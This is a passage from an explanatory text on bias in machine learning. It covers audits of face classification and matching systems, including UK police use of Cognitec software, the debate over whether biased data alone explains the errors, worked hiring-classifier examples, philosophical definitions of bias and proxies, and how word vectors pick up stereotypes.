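The learner picks the rule that makes 39 mistakes over the one that makes 50, and nearly a third of people with glasses get the wrong result. With ten times as many photographs in the same proportions, the rules would make 390 and 500 mistakes, and the learner would pick the same one. Unlike the variance that Chen and colleagues found, this error does not shrink as the training set grows.

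Changing the mix of people in the training set helps. With 800 people without glasses and 200 with them, the first rule would make 8 + 60 = 68 mistakes and the second 40 + 10 = 50, so the learner would choose the second. It would switch once people with glasses made up about 14 per cent of the set.

The office could get the same result without new photographs by counting each mistake on people with glasses twice. The totals would then be 9 + 60 = 69 for the first rule and 45 + 10 = 55 for the second, so the learner would again choose the second. A more flexible model might avoid the choice by detecting glasses and using a different rule for each case, which would leave 9 + 5 = 14 mistakes. So the missing photographs explain the error only if the developer has settled on this kind of rule and this way of adding up mistakes.

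### Guessing gender from a photograph

News reports often use the term "facial recognition" for several different tasks. A gender classifier assigns a face to a category without identifying the person, and its errors are wrong labels. Identity matching estimates whether two photographs show the same person, and it may mistake one person for another.

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested gender classifiers in *Gender Shades* (2018). They found that two photograph collections researchers used for testing showed mostly people with lighter skin (79.6 and 86.2 per cent), so they made their own from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labelled each person female or male, graded the skin on a six-point scale that dermatologists use, and ran the portraits through classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii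 (Face++).

The three products misclassified between 6.3 and 12.1 per cent of all faces, but their error rates differed widely between groups. No product misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, while two of the three misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women. Random guessing would be wrong half the time on this task.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions, and published the results the next year in *Actionable Auditing*. The second audit also covered Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos.

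| Product | Error on all faces, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

The companies that Buolamwini and Gebru had named improved quickly, while the two companies audited for the first time had error rates close to those found in the first audit. This is fair evidence that the original errors were avoidable and that publicity did more than any new discovery to remove them. It is weaker evidence about how well the new versions worked on other kinds of images, because the companies knew what sort of portraits the auditors would use. Microsoft said it had both collected more varied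 photographs and improved the classifier, so its results cannot show how much the data alone contributed.

Skin colour itself may not have misled the programs. When Vidya Muthukumar and colleagues at IBM (2018) changed only the skin tone in photographs of faces, a gender classifier's output hardly changed. Their analysis suggested that the classifier relied on the shape of lips, eyes and cheeks, and on lip and eye make-up, which it treated as a strong sign of a woman. If so, the errors may have come from both a shortcut and missing data, because a classifier trained on few images of Black women has little chance to learn that make-up is a poor guide to gender. The shortcut also reflects a fairly old idea about what women look like.

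All the photographs of 2018 are history as far as products are concerned, and none of these error rates describes software on sale now.

### Matching faces to identities

A face-matching program turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. The operator sets a threshold, and a pair that scores above it counts as a match. If the program learned few distinctions among one group's faces in training, their lists will tend to be similar, and more pairs of strangers in that group will count as matches.

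The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition programs in 2019. Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka reported that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common in some groups than in others. Rates were generally highest for West African, East African and East Asian faces and lowest for Eastern European ones. Several programs developed in China, however, had low rates for East Asian faces. The simplest explanation is that developers train their programs on the faces most readily available to them.

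Not every program had the problem. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* emphasises that identification programs from six suppliers had no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups, and that more accurate programs generally had smaller gaps. The association represents the industry and has an interest in that reading, but these results do weaken the idea that unequal errors are built into the technology.

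NIST still tests new programs as companies submit them, and a single supplier's results can change a good deal between versions. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the German company Cognitec's results in NIST's demographic tests improved between a 2018 version and one submitted in 2024, including for older West African women, the group with the most false matches.

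British police were using an older version of Cognitec's software to search about 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the government published that December, gives the results of a test of that version. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. It had balanced this collection to include about 30,000 photographs of each sex for Asian, Black and white people. The collection included the volunteer's own photograph in 3,513 searches and excluded it in another 3,914, so any match in the second group was false.

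When the program listed the closest faces without applying a threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, which left almost no room for a difference between groups. The differences appeared in searches for people who were not in the database.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
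|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, 9.9 per cent of searches for Black women who weren't in the collection produced a false match, about a hundred times the rate for white women. The exact ratio is uncertain, because the rate for white women was so low that one or two more errors would change it a lot, and only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. It is much more certain that there was a large difference. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the program missed 13 per cent of Black volunteers who were in the collection, compared with 9 per cent of white and 2 per cent of Asian volunteers.

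Black men had few false matches at a threshold of 0.8, fewer than Asian men. A program that had absorbed the stereotype of Black men as criminals might have falsely matched them more often. The pattern looks more like a weakness in telling certain faces apart, although the National Physical Laboratory measured only the differences, not their cause.

The people at risk are those whose photographs the police already hold, because they could become suspects if the program wrongly lists them as candidates. Who is wrongly listed depends on both the program and whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 37 per cent of the false top candidates if the police searched equally often for members of all six groups, but 9 per cent if searches were in proportion to arrests. Even the lower figure is high relative to their share of those arrests, which was only about 1 per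 cent. White men accounted for 69 per cent of the arrests but would make up 29 per cent of the false top candidates.

### What the police did about it

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes the problem as confined to "a limited set of circumstances". It points out that a trained operator and then an investigating officer must check every possible match, and that a match counts as intelligence, not evidence. It reports around 25,000 searches a month.

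Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month. The Home Office and the council would not disclose which threshold was in use at the time of the report.

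That fall is much bigger than you would expect from the laboratory's figures, since even at 0.9 the program found 91.9 per cent of the people it could have found. Some of the lost matches were presumably false. But the laboratory used sharp, well-framed photographs, and a blurred still from a security camera may score low even against the right person, so some of the lost leads were probably real. The number of each can't be worked out from a count of possible matches. No force had reported a wrongful arrest from these searches by November 2025, according to the documents, but nobody knows how many people officers had questioned after a false match.

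Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to the government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics*. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of it only just before publication, over a year later, and its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls the delay disappointing.

The government had by then bought a replacement program and expected to start using it in 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published that November, gives 2027 as the date for forces to start adopting it. The announcement also promises a requirement for independent testing by age, gender and race, and a watchdog that could seek court orders against forces. It describes the new program as "without bias", a stronger claim than the earlier one of no statistically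 significant bias. A test with a few hundred volunteers can fail to detect a difference that would matter over hundreds of thousands of searches.

The program's unequal errors may well have begun as a technical fault. But once the police chiefs knew that a different setting would reduce these errors, keeping the old one was a decision about which mistakes to accept and who should bear them.

### Is it the data?

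Computer scientists argued over this division between fault and decision in June 2020, after a program called PULSE turned a heavily pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into a sharp picture of a white man. PULSE, developed at Duke University, searches the faces that a second program, StyleGAN, can generate until it finds one that would look like the given picture when pixelated. Many different faces meet this condition, so recovering the original is impossible.

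Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". StyleGAN had learned from Flickr photographs that showed mostly white people, and LeCun argued that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everybody look African. Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI research team, replied that she was tired of this framing: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." LeCun later listed other possible sources of bias, including the model's design, the quantity it is trained to minimise and the way people use it, but maintained that the data accounted for the result in this case.

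LeCun was probably right that training on faces from Senegal would have produced different pictures, much as programs developed in China made fewer false matches on East Asian faces. But that doesn't make the data the only cause. PULSE's developers also chose to display one sharp face without indicating that many others fitted equally well. Displaying twenty varied faces would have made it clear that each was a guess, not a photograph of the person. Gebru was also writing about harms, a wider subject than errors. A description of the training set would not include, for example, the harm police do when they act on a false match.

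Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, made the technical case against blaming bias on data alone in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021). She argued that developers make many choices that barely change average accuracy but shift errors onto rare cases. For example, they may delete most of a model's internal connections so that it fits on a phone. This often removes what the model had learned about unusual examples while preserving its performance on common ones.

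Privacy protection can have a similar effect. One method limits how much any single example can influence the model, so that nobody can work out who was in the training set. This barely reduces accuracy on common types of face, because thousands of similar examples push the model in the same direction, but it reduces accuracy more on rare types, which depend on only a few examples. Models also tend to learn common patterns before rare ones, so a developer who stops training once the average error levels off may stop too soon for the rare cases.

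Hooker argues that no perfectly balanced training set exists. A developer might balance faces by gender and skin colour and still have few old people in headscarves or few people photographed in dim light, and most large collections have no record of such details. This matters because a defender of LeCun's position could say that all these choices, including compression, do harm only because some cases are rare in the training data. If some gaps will always remain, it makes sense to choose models that cope with them.

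In the passport example, adding photographs of people with glasses fixed the error, and so did keeping the old photographs and counting errors on people with glasses twice. Whether this is called a data problem or a model problem depends mostly on which part is assumed to be fixed. Changing the data may often be better, because new examples can teach a model distinctions that reweighting the old ones cannot. The developer is still responsible for noticing what the data lacks.

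### Why the photographs were missing

Researchers used to photograph people in studios, which gave them small collections of similar pictures. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, an essay on fairness in AI, describes how they moved to the web, where programs could gather millions of images. ImageNet, the best-known collection, has 14 million. Many collections drew on Flickr, most of whose users live in rich Western countries. Taking whatever images were plentiful and free was enough to make the collections lopsided, even without deliberate exclusion.

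Missing data causes similar errors with objects and roads. Programs trained mostly on pictures from richer countries are worse at recognising household items from poorer ones, where soap, for instance, may look different. In 2012 a Boston company released an app that detected potholes from the jolts to a driver's phone. People in poorer districts were less likely to own a smartphone, so the data undercounted potholes there. A city that used the data to direct repairs would have neglected those districts, even if the engineers had no prejudice against the people living there.

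Such gaps are hard to correct. Taking more faces from the web means using them without consent, and companies have begun to face legal consequences for that. IBM withdrew a deliberately varied collection after people sued, though according to the essay, other Flickr collections that made no special claim to variety stayed online without facing lawsuits. Commissioning new photographs avoids the consent problem but is expensive per picture, and some countries forbid sending their residents' data abroad. Developers also need to record who is in the pictures to know whether the collection is balanced, but countries define ethnic groups differently, some refuse to collect the information, and people may reasonably worry about what a company will do with it.

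Sony's researchers described FHIBE, a collection of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, in *Nature* in November 2025. Everyone pictured gave consent, was paid, reported their own ancestry, age and pronouns, and can withdraw their pictures later. Collecting photographs this way is expensive, and FHIBE is far smaller than ImageNet. Sony intended it for testing models, not for training them. Developers can use it to discover that a model fails for some people, but they must still find the training examples to fix it.

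FHIBE's detailed records also let researchers look for the causes of differences in accuracy between groups. Some models were less accurate for people who use "she" and "her", and the researchers traced part of this gap to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. A developer who knew only about the gender gap might have added more women to the training set and still not covered the range of hairstyles. In that case, the technical explanation is more useful than the social label. A technical explanation is less adequate for Google Photos, which tagged two Black people as gorillas in 2015. Too few photographs of Black people in the training data could explain why the program misclassified them, but not why its mistake repeated a racist insult.

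## When a misclassification mirrors a human stereotype

Statistical bias and social bias are judged against different standards. An engineer finds statistical bias by comparing a learner's predictions with the labels. To find social bias, someone must first say how a model should treat or depict people. A learner can have either bias without the other. The single-fact rule that kept rejecting inexperienced applicants with a degree and a referral had statistical bias, but nobody holds a stereotype about such applicants. In the reverse case, a classifier trained on prejudiced decisions can do more than copy them, as a made-up hiring record shows.

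### A classifier with no statistical bias

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a company, and 500 of each are qualified. The managers hire 450 of the qualified men, 200 of the qualified women and nobody else. The company then trains a classifier to predict the managers' decisions from two facts, qualification and gender.

There are only four kinds of applicant, and the best prediction for each kind is whatever the managers usually did. They hired 90 per cent of the qualified men, so the classifier accepts all 500. They hired 40 per cent of the qualified women, so it rejects all 500. It also rejects every unqualified applicant. Its predictions differ from the managers' decisions for 50 men whom they turned down and 200 women whom they hired, which is 250 mistakes in 2,000, or 12.5 per cent.

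No classifier that sees only these two facts can do better. Nearly every large training set from this company would produce the same rule, and the rule gives the optimal prediction for every applicant, so B = 0 in Domingos's terms. The 250 errors count as noise because the managers made different decisions about applicants who look identical in the data. An engineer checking for statistical bias would find none, yet the classifier wrongly rejects every qualified woman, while the managers hired 200 of them.

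The company could hide gender from the learner. The managers hired 650 of the 1,000 qualified applicants, so a classifier given only qualification accepts all 1,000. But real application forms contain proxies for gender. Suppose 250 of the qualified women went to a women's college, and the managers hired 100 of them, the same 40 per cent as before. A classifier given qualification and college will reject those 250 women and accept every other qualified applicant.

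| Who decides | Disagreements with the managers' record | Mistakes about who is qualified | Qualified women accepted, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The managers | 0 | 350 (17.5%) | 200 |
| Classifier using qualification and gender | 250 (12.5%) | 500 (25%) | 0 |
| Classifier using qualification and college | 300 (15%) | 250 (12.5%) | 250 |
| Classifier using qualification only | 350 (17.5%) | 0 | 500 |

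The classifier that best matches the record accepts no women and is the worst of the three at identifying qualified people, but a company that compared them by test error would choose it.

### Labels, facts and treatment

The table compares each decision-maker's decisions with the labels and with the facts the labels are supposed to reflect. Both are known in the example, but a real company usually has only the labels.

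Courts have the same difficulty with programs that predict reoffending. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) point out that the COMPAS data record whether the police rearrested someone, while the court wants to know whether the person committed another crime. Where police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, the same conduct leads to more arrests there. Critics who say that fairness measures make predictions less accurate usually measure accuracy against rearrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai answer that a model can become less accurate about rearrests without becoming less accurate about crime. Their logic is sound, and the hiring table gives an example. It is harder to demonstrate for actual defendants because, as they acknowledge, reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist. Anyone who claims that a corrected model predicts crime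 better has to rely on another proxy for crime.

A third standard is how an organisation ought to treat people, and a model can violate it while getting the facts right. Race and sex often help to predict whether someone will repay a loan or do a job well, but the law restricts their use anyway. Hellman (2025), a legal scholar, thinks it is right to, and notes in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* that courts sometimes justify the bans by calling these traits irrelevant to such outcomes. By contrast, a company that drew lots among its applicants would often be wrong about who was qualified, but it would not favour men or women.

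People who agree that a program should treat two groups equally may still want incompatible kinds of equality. Suppose a program flags 60 of 100 defendants in one group as high-risk and 20 of 100 in another. In both groups, the police later rearrest 60 per cent of the people the program flagged and 20 per cent of the rest. A flag therefore indicates the same chance of rearrest in both groups. But among people whom the police never rearrest, the program flagged 43 per cent of the first group (24 of 56) and 11 per cent of the second (8 of 72).

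COMPAS has a similar pattern. *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* (Edenberg and Wood, 2023) describes its scores as only slightly less predictive for Black men than for white men, although it produced many more false positives for Black defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that if two groups' rearrest rates differ and the predictions are imperfect, scores that mean the same thing in both groups must produce unequal errors of some kind. Deciding which inequality matters more requires a value judgment.

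### What philosophers mean by "bias"

Philosophers have tried to define bias broadly enough to cover all these standards. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use the word for any deviation from a standard, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Their example is a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh. It may have learned that city's driving habits perfectly, and so be unbiased relative to Pittsburgh but biased relative to the United States, where its makers intend to sell it. Similarly, the hiring classifier is unbiased relative to the managers' decisions but badly biased relative to qualification.

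Danks and London also stress that a deviation from one standard only suggests a deviation from another. They cite figures showing that women made up 7.8 per cent of aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate statistically from the population, but whether either deviation is also a moral bias depends on how it came about and on what the distribution of jobs ought to be. Sometimes a developer has to choose between two biases. If the law forbids using a trait that helps prediction, a model deviates from the legal standard if it uses the trait and from the statistical standard if it doesn't. Danks and London doubt that "unbiased" has a clear meaning in such a case.

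Waters and Honenberger (2025) argue in *AI biases as asymmetries* that defining bias as deviation from a standard is too broad. A crime deviates from legal standards, and an athlete who fails a tryout deviates from the team's standard, but neither is an example of bias.

Thomas Kelly, in *Bias* (2022), narrows the idea to systematic departures. He argues that when people use "biased" as a criticism, they mean that someone or something systematically departs from a genuine norm. A biased coin also departs from a standard, but calling it biased isn't a criticism. Kelly observes that the norms in typical cases of bias are symmetries, which require us to treat like cases alike. A referee who calls fouls on only one team violates a symmetry, and so does the hiring classifier, which accepts one qualified person and rejects another.

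Some systematic mistakes don't look like bias. A reviewer of Kelly's *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines a referee who always confuses two kinds of foul, but does so equally often for both teams. His errors are systematic, but he is incompetent, not biased. Kelly discusses a similar case, a person who always makes the same mistake in long division, and replies that his account usefully refines the ordinary concept of bias and may differ from common usage at the edges. The reviewer thinks it differs by more than that. The referee is a helpful example for machine learning because engineers would readily say that his calls have a statistical bias, even though he favours neither team.

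Symmetry also has a limit, because people must first agree on which cases are alike. A manager who believed that women leave jobs sooner would deny that a man and a woman with the same qualifications were like cases. Under Kelly's definition, this is a disagreement about relevance, but the definition does not provide a way to settle it.

Waters and Honenberger adopt the symmetry definition and conclude that many biases are harmless or necessary. They give three reasons for rejecting a bias: it makes a model misrepresent something, it leads to unfair treatment, or it breaks a rule of good reasoning. A 2024 preprint of *AI Biases as Asymmetries* presented error, inequality and process biases as three classes of broken symmetry. The published version improves on this by treating them as grounds for objection, since a single bias often falls under more than one. The hiring classifier, for example,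 treats women unfairly. It also misrepresents who is qualified, although an engineer could deny this by saying it was only meant to represent the managers.

Two of Waters and Honenberger's examples show how much depends on the word "unfair". A language model may associate "male" more strongly than "female" with both "prostate" and "doctor". Waters and Honenberger accept the first association and reject the second. Both asymmetries have the same mathematical form, and in a country where most doctors are men, both would also match the facts. The second differs in that it can affect who gets a job or whom a patient believes.

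Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing any neutral sense of "bias", one that isn't a criticism. Gabbrielle Johnson, by contrast, holds that bias is whatever lets a mind or a program choose between conclusions that the evidence leaves open, which is close to Mitchell's inductive bias. Kelly, in *In Defense of Bias*, answers that in many typical cases of bias the evidence doesn't leave the conclusion open. The hiring classifier supports his view to some extent, because its training data are ample for every kind of applicant and settle what the managers usually did.

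Edenberg and Wood worry, more practically, that a neutral vocabulary lets companies avoid responsibility. If every model is biased in some sense, an accusation of bias starts to sound like a truism. This risk is real, but Danks and London's definition offers some protection, because under it anyone who calls a model unbiased must name the standard. A company that answered "relative to our managers' past decisions" would reveal that its model could still reproduce any bias in those decisions.

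### Where the pattern came from and what the output repeats

An output can mirror a stereotype by origin, meaning that the training data carried the stereotype into the model, as the managers' decisions did. It can also mirror one by content, meaning that it matches a stereotype about a group, whatever the cause. An output often does both, but the same content can have quite different origins.

In *Algorithmic Bias* (2020), Johnson gives the example of a program that predicts from people's ages whether they are good or bad with computers. To classify a new person, it finds the five people in the training set closest in age and takes a majority vote of their labels. If older people in the training set are mostly labeled "bad", the program will label an older newcomer "bad" too.

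Johnson describes three ways the training set could have come to look like this. The programmer might have collected it at a library on the day when teenagers were teaching care home residents to use social media, so the sample contained unusually skilled young people and unusually unskilled old ones. The person who labelled the examples might have been prejudiced and marked competent older people as bad with computers. Or the sample and the labels might both be sound, because older people in that society struggle with computers more often, perhaps because of how it has treated them.

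All three cases produce the same output, which matches a familiar stereotype. In the first, the cause was a poor choice of day, which an engineer could correct by sampling on other days. The second is the only case in which someone's stereotype entered the data directly. In the third, the data contain no error to correct.

The program only measures distances between ages and counts votes, and its code contains no belief about old people. Johnson calls this kind of bias "truly implicit" and thinks some human biases work the same way. She imagines two academics who each rush to help an elderly colleague, Jan, join a video call. The first explains that old people are bad with computers, while the second sincerely says that age makes no difference. The second academic might have an unconscious belief about old people, or she might have no such belief and just be reacting to Jan's resemblance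 to people she has helped before. If she has no such belief, examining her beliefs one at a time would not reveal the stereotype, just as reading the program's code would not.

### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos had grouped pictures of him and a friend under the label "gorillas". In content, the label clearly mirrors a comparison racists have used for centuries to deny that Black people are fully human, though the comparison isn't strictly a stereotype because it ascribes no trait or role to them. The misclassification is an example of representational harm, in which a system depicts a group in a way that demeans, stereotypes or erases it.

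The origin is much less clear. Johnson mentions Google's photo-tagging among cases where there is no reason to think that programmers wrote the bias into the code. Some training images may have had racist captions, or there may have been too few dark-skinned faces. Yonatan Zunger, then a senior engineer at Google, apologised on Twitter and said that the program had earlier tagged people of all races as dogs, for similar reasons. If so, the same technical weakness produced both mistakes. Calling a white man a dog is a silly error, but the label Alciné received repeated an insult that people had used in earnest, and it would have done so even if the training set had contained no racism.

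The harm did not depend on what caused the error, but the remedy does. More photographs of Black people would help with a shortage, while racist captions would have to be removed. Responsibility doesn't depend on the cause in any simple way, because a company that sells a program for labelling people's photographs can be expected to know which labels would be insulting and to test for them before release.

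Google responded by stopping the program from using the label. Wired magazine tested the service in January 2018 and found that a search for "gorilla" returned nothing, even in a collection that contained pictures of gorillas. The New York Times found the same in 2023. The change made the program less accurate, since it now missed every gorilla, but improved its treatment of people, because it could no longer apply the insulting label to them. Danks and London allow for this kind of trade-off, in which a developer accepts a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. It was reasonable as an emergency measure, since most users lose almost nothing by being unable to search for gorillas.

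The block stopped the offensive label from appearing but did not fix the cause of the error. The program was no better at recognizing dark-skinned faces, so any less notorious mistakes it made about Black people would have continued. The block was still in place after eight years, which suggests that Google either had not solved the underlying problem or did not trust its solution enough to risk a repetition.

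### When the generalisation is accurate

The hardest objection to treating stereotypes as a fault in models is that some stereotypes may be true, at least on average. If older people do struggle more with computers, a program that predicts this has learned something about the world. On this view, critics who want the prediction corrected are asking for a less accurate program.

Psychologists disagree about how often stereotypes are accurate. Lee Jussim of Rutgers University argued in *Social Perception and Social Reality* (2012) that many of them are. He drew on studies that compared people's estimates, such as the share of a group that had finished school, with census figures. The estimates often matched the real differences between groups quite closely, although beliefs about national character were much less accurate.

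Lin Bian and Andrei Cimpian replied in 2017 that most stereotypes are general statements rather than estimates of percentages. People accept the statement "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus", for example, even though very few mosquitoes carry it. Similarly, someone might correctly estimate the percentage of women in engineering and still believe that women are unsuited to it. Critics also question how researchers measure accuracy. If researchers check beliefs about women's personalities against women's descriptions of themselves, the same stereotype may have influenced both. A stereotype also usually implies that a difference comes from the nature of the group, which a correct percentage can't establish.

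Jussim's evidence is a good reason not to define stereotypes as false beliefs, but it is a weaker defence of a classifier, which has to make a prediction about each person. Suppose 60 per cent of the people over 70 in a town struggle with video calls, and 20 per cent of those under 40 do. The most accurate prediction from age alone is that every older person will struggle and no younger person will. This underestimates 40 per cent of the older people and overestimates 20 per cent of the younger ones. Even though the training statistics and labels were correct, the classifier applies the stereotype to every older person.

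The defender can correctly reply that no rule based on age would make fewer mistakes, but the developer chose to use age alone. Asking whether Jan has ever joined a video call would probably predict more and would insult her less. Danks and London consider a harder case, in which gender is correlated with a trait that is relevant to the job and unobjectionable to use, but hard to measure. They leave open whether an employer may then use gender instead. The employer should at least have tried to measure the trait, which is also Chen and colleagues' remedy for noise.

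Johnson replies that the facts themselves have a history. Human vision assumes that light comes from above, which is usually true on Earth. Similarly, a program that makes predictions about a society shaped by discrimination will adopt assumptions that suit that society, and they will work until the society changes. Her example is a philosophy department that hides applicants' names and judges them by their publications. Women make up about 25 per cent of philosophy faculty, but they write only 14 to 16 per cent of the papers in the journals that one study examined. A department that relies on publications will therefore favour men, and one that ignores them gives up a sensible measure of academic success.

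Johnson concludes that avoiding such proxies may reduce accuracy, and that no purely algorithmic solution exists. But she adds that "accuracy" here means agreement with a measure of success that the same history has shaped. In the hiring table, ignoring gender reduced agreement with the managers but removed every mistake about qualification. Finding the right measure does not always remove the conflict between accuracy and avoiding proxies, because sometimes a group whose members have less money really will repay fewer loans.

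### Judging one person by a group

If a trait such as sex does help prediction, a critic has to explain what is wrong with using it. It isn't enough to say that everyone deserves to be judged as an individual, because a classifier that relies on years of experience also judges applicants by how other people with the same experience performed, and few people object to that.

Race and sex differ from traits such as work experience partly because the same people lose repeatedly. An applicant with little experience can gain more, and different employers want different amounts of it. A woman who loses an opportunity because of her sex is likely to lose others for the same reason. If earlier discrimination lowered a group's average, judging people by that average also harms them a second time. The philosopher Rima Basu goes further, arguing that a belief about someone based on race can wrong that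 person even if the evidence supports it. Tamar Gendler accepts that refusing to use such statistics has a drawback, because it means ignoring evidence. Unlike a private person forming a belief, a bank or an employer can at least decide openly which evidence it will ignore.

Banning the use of race or sex raises the question of which other features count as proxies for them. Hellman sorts the answers into three groups and tests them on two cases. In the first, a life insurer may not use genetic information, but its program detects who belongs to a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. In the second, a bank's program has no data on race but uses postcodes, and so excludes many Black and Latino borrowers.

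Some answers are statistical. Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz count a feature as a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with the forbidden trait. This definition gives the expected answer for the Facebook group but not for the postcode, because the postcode also reflects income and would still help predict repayment among people of the same race.

Explanatory accounts define a proxy by its history. Hellman proposed, and then criticised, the view that a feature is a proxy if discrimination or injustice explains its correlation with the protected trait. Johnson has since defended a related theory that doesn't require a correlation today, as long as past discrimination explains why the feature picks out the people it does. These accounts count postcode as a proxy, because segregation helped determine who lives where, but they miss a Facebook group for people with a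 genetic disease, who would want to meet each other even in a perfectly just society.

The third family of accounts, which includes American constitutional law, depends on intention. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifelong preference for state jobs. By Hellman's figures, 97.7 per cent of veterans were men at the time, but the court upheld the law because the state had not adopted it to exclude women. A program has no intentions, so on this account a company could use almost any proxy that its program found by itself.

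The women's college in the hiring example is a proxy on the statistical account, because the managers hired the same share of qualified women, 40 per cent, whether or not they had gone to one. It is probably also a proxy on the explanatory account, since women founded such colleges partly because other colleges would not admit them. It is not a proxy on the intentional account. Hellman concludes that we cannot choose between these accounts by examining the word "proxy". The choice depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some traits, and people disagree about both.

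### Testing for a mirrored stereotype

Some tests can still narrow down what has gone wrong in a particular model. The simplest is to change only the group term in an input and see whether the output changes. The first hiring classifier would fail this test, because changing "woman" to "man" on a qualified application turns a rejection into an acceptance. Waters and Honenberger recommend replacing names, places and other details that suggest a group.

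The classifier that uses college would pass a test that swaps the applicant's gender, because gender isn't an input, yet it rejects 250 qualified women. To detect this, the tester would have to change the college as well, and then someone could object that the two applications differ in education. A changed output can also be correct. For example, a medical program should change its answer when "male" becomes "female" in a question about prostate cancer. A changed output shows that the model uses a group term, but a person still has to judge whether it should.

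Another test compares the direction of the errors with beliefs people are known to hold. All 500 of the first classifier's mistakes wrongly rejected qualified women, whereas errors from mere confusion would affect both sexes. By this test, the British police software's false matches did not mirror the stereotype of Black men as criminals.

A single match with a stereotype is weak evidence, because an error that could go either way will go the stereotyped way half the time by luck. If a tester wrote down ten independent predictions in advance, the probability of all ten coming true by luck would be 1 in 1,024. Few stereotypes are independent of each other, so the real probability would be higher. The test also needs a record of the facts in addition to the labels. Even a strong result shows only that the errors match the content of the stereotypes. The errors might still come from an unlucky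 sample like the one from Johnson's library.

Retraining gives better evidence of where the errors come from. If the developer adds more examples of a group and the errors go away, the group was probably too rare in the training set. In the hiring case, adding 5,000 more women whom the same managers had judged in the same way would change nothing, which suggests that the errors come from the labels.

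The developer could then add examples that go against the pattern. Johnson suggests this for a program that has learned from past candidates that people in feminine clothes do not become president. Adding 101 records of qualified women who were hired would bring the total to 301 hired out of 601, just over half, and the classifier would accept every qualified woman. Johnson warns that real examples of this kind are scarce for the same reason that the pattern exists, so the developer may have to invent them. Invented records make the training set less accurate about what the managers did. On the original record, the retrained classifier would make 350 mistakes instead of 250, so it would score worse than the first classifier on the company's usual test.

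## How text and images pass stereotypes to models

In the hiring example, the classifier learned prejudice from its labels, because managers had rejected qualified women. Ordinary text has no such labels, yet programs trained on billions of sentences from the web still learn to associate nurses with women. They learn this from the words that writers put near each other, which is also how they learn everything useful about language.

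### Words and their neighbours

A program can't do arithmetic on the word "nurse", so the word has to be represented by numbers. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word based on the other words that appear near it in text. The simplest kind is a list of counts. Suppose a program counts how often "she", "he" and "work" appear within a few words of "woman", "man", "nurse" and "surgeon" in a small collection of text.

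| Word | Near "she" | Near "he" | Near "work" | Cosine with "woman" | Cosine with "man" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| man | 2 | 9 | 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| nurse | 6 | 2 | 9 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| surgeon | 2 | 6 | 9 | 0.69 | 0.93 |

The cosine measures how similar two vectors are. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and, for counts like these, 0 if the words share no neighbours. The program calculates it by multiplying the matching numbers, adding the results and dividing the total by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For "nurse" and "woman", the total is 6 × 9 + 2 × 2 + 9 × 6 = 112. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 11 for all four words, so the cosine is 112 / 121 = 0.93. For "nurse" and "man", it is 84 / 121 = 0.69.

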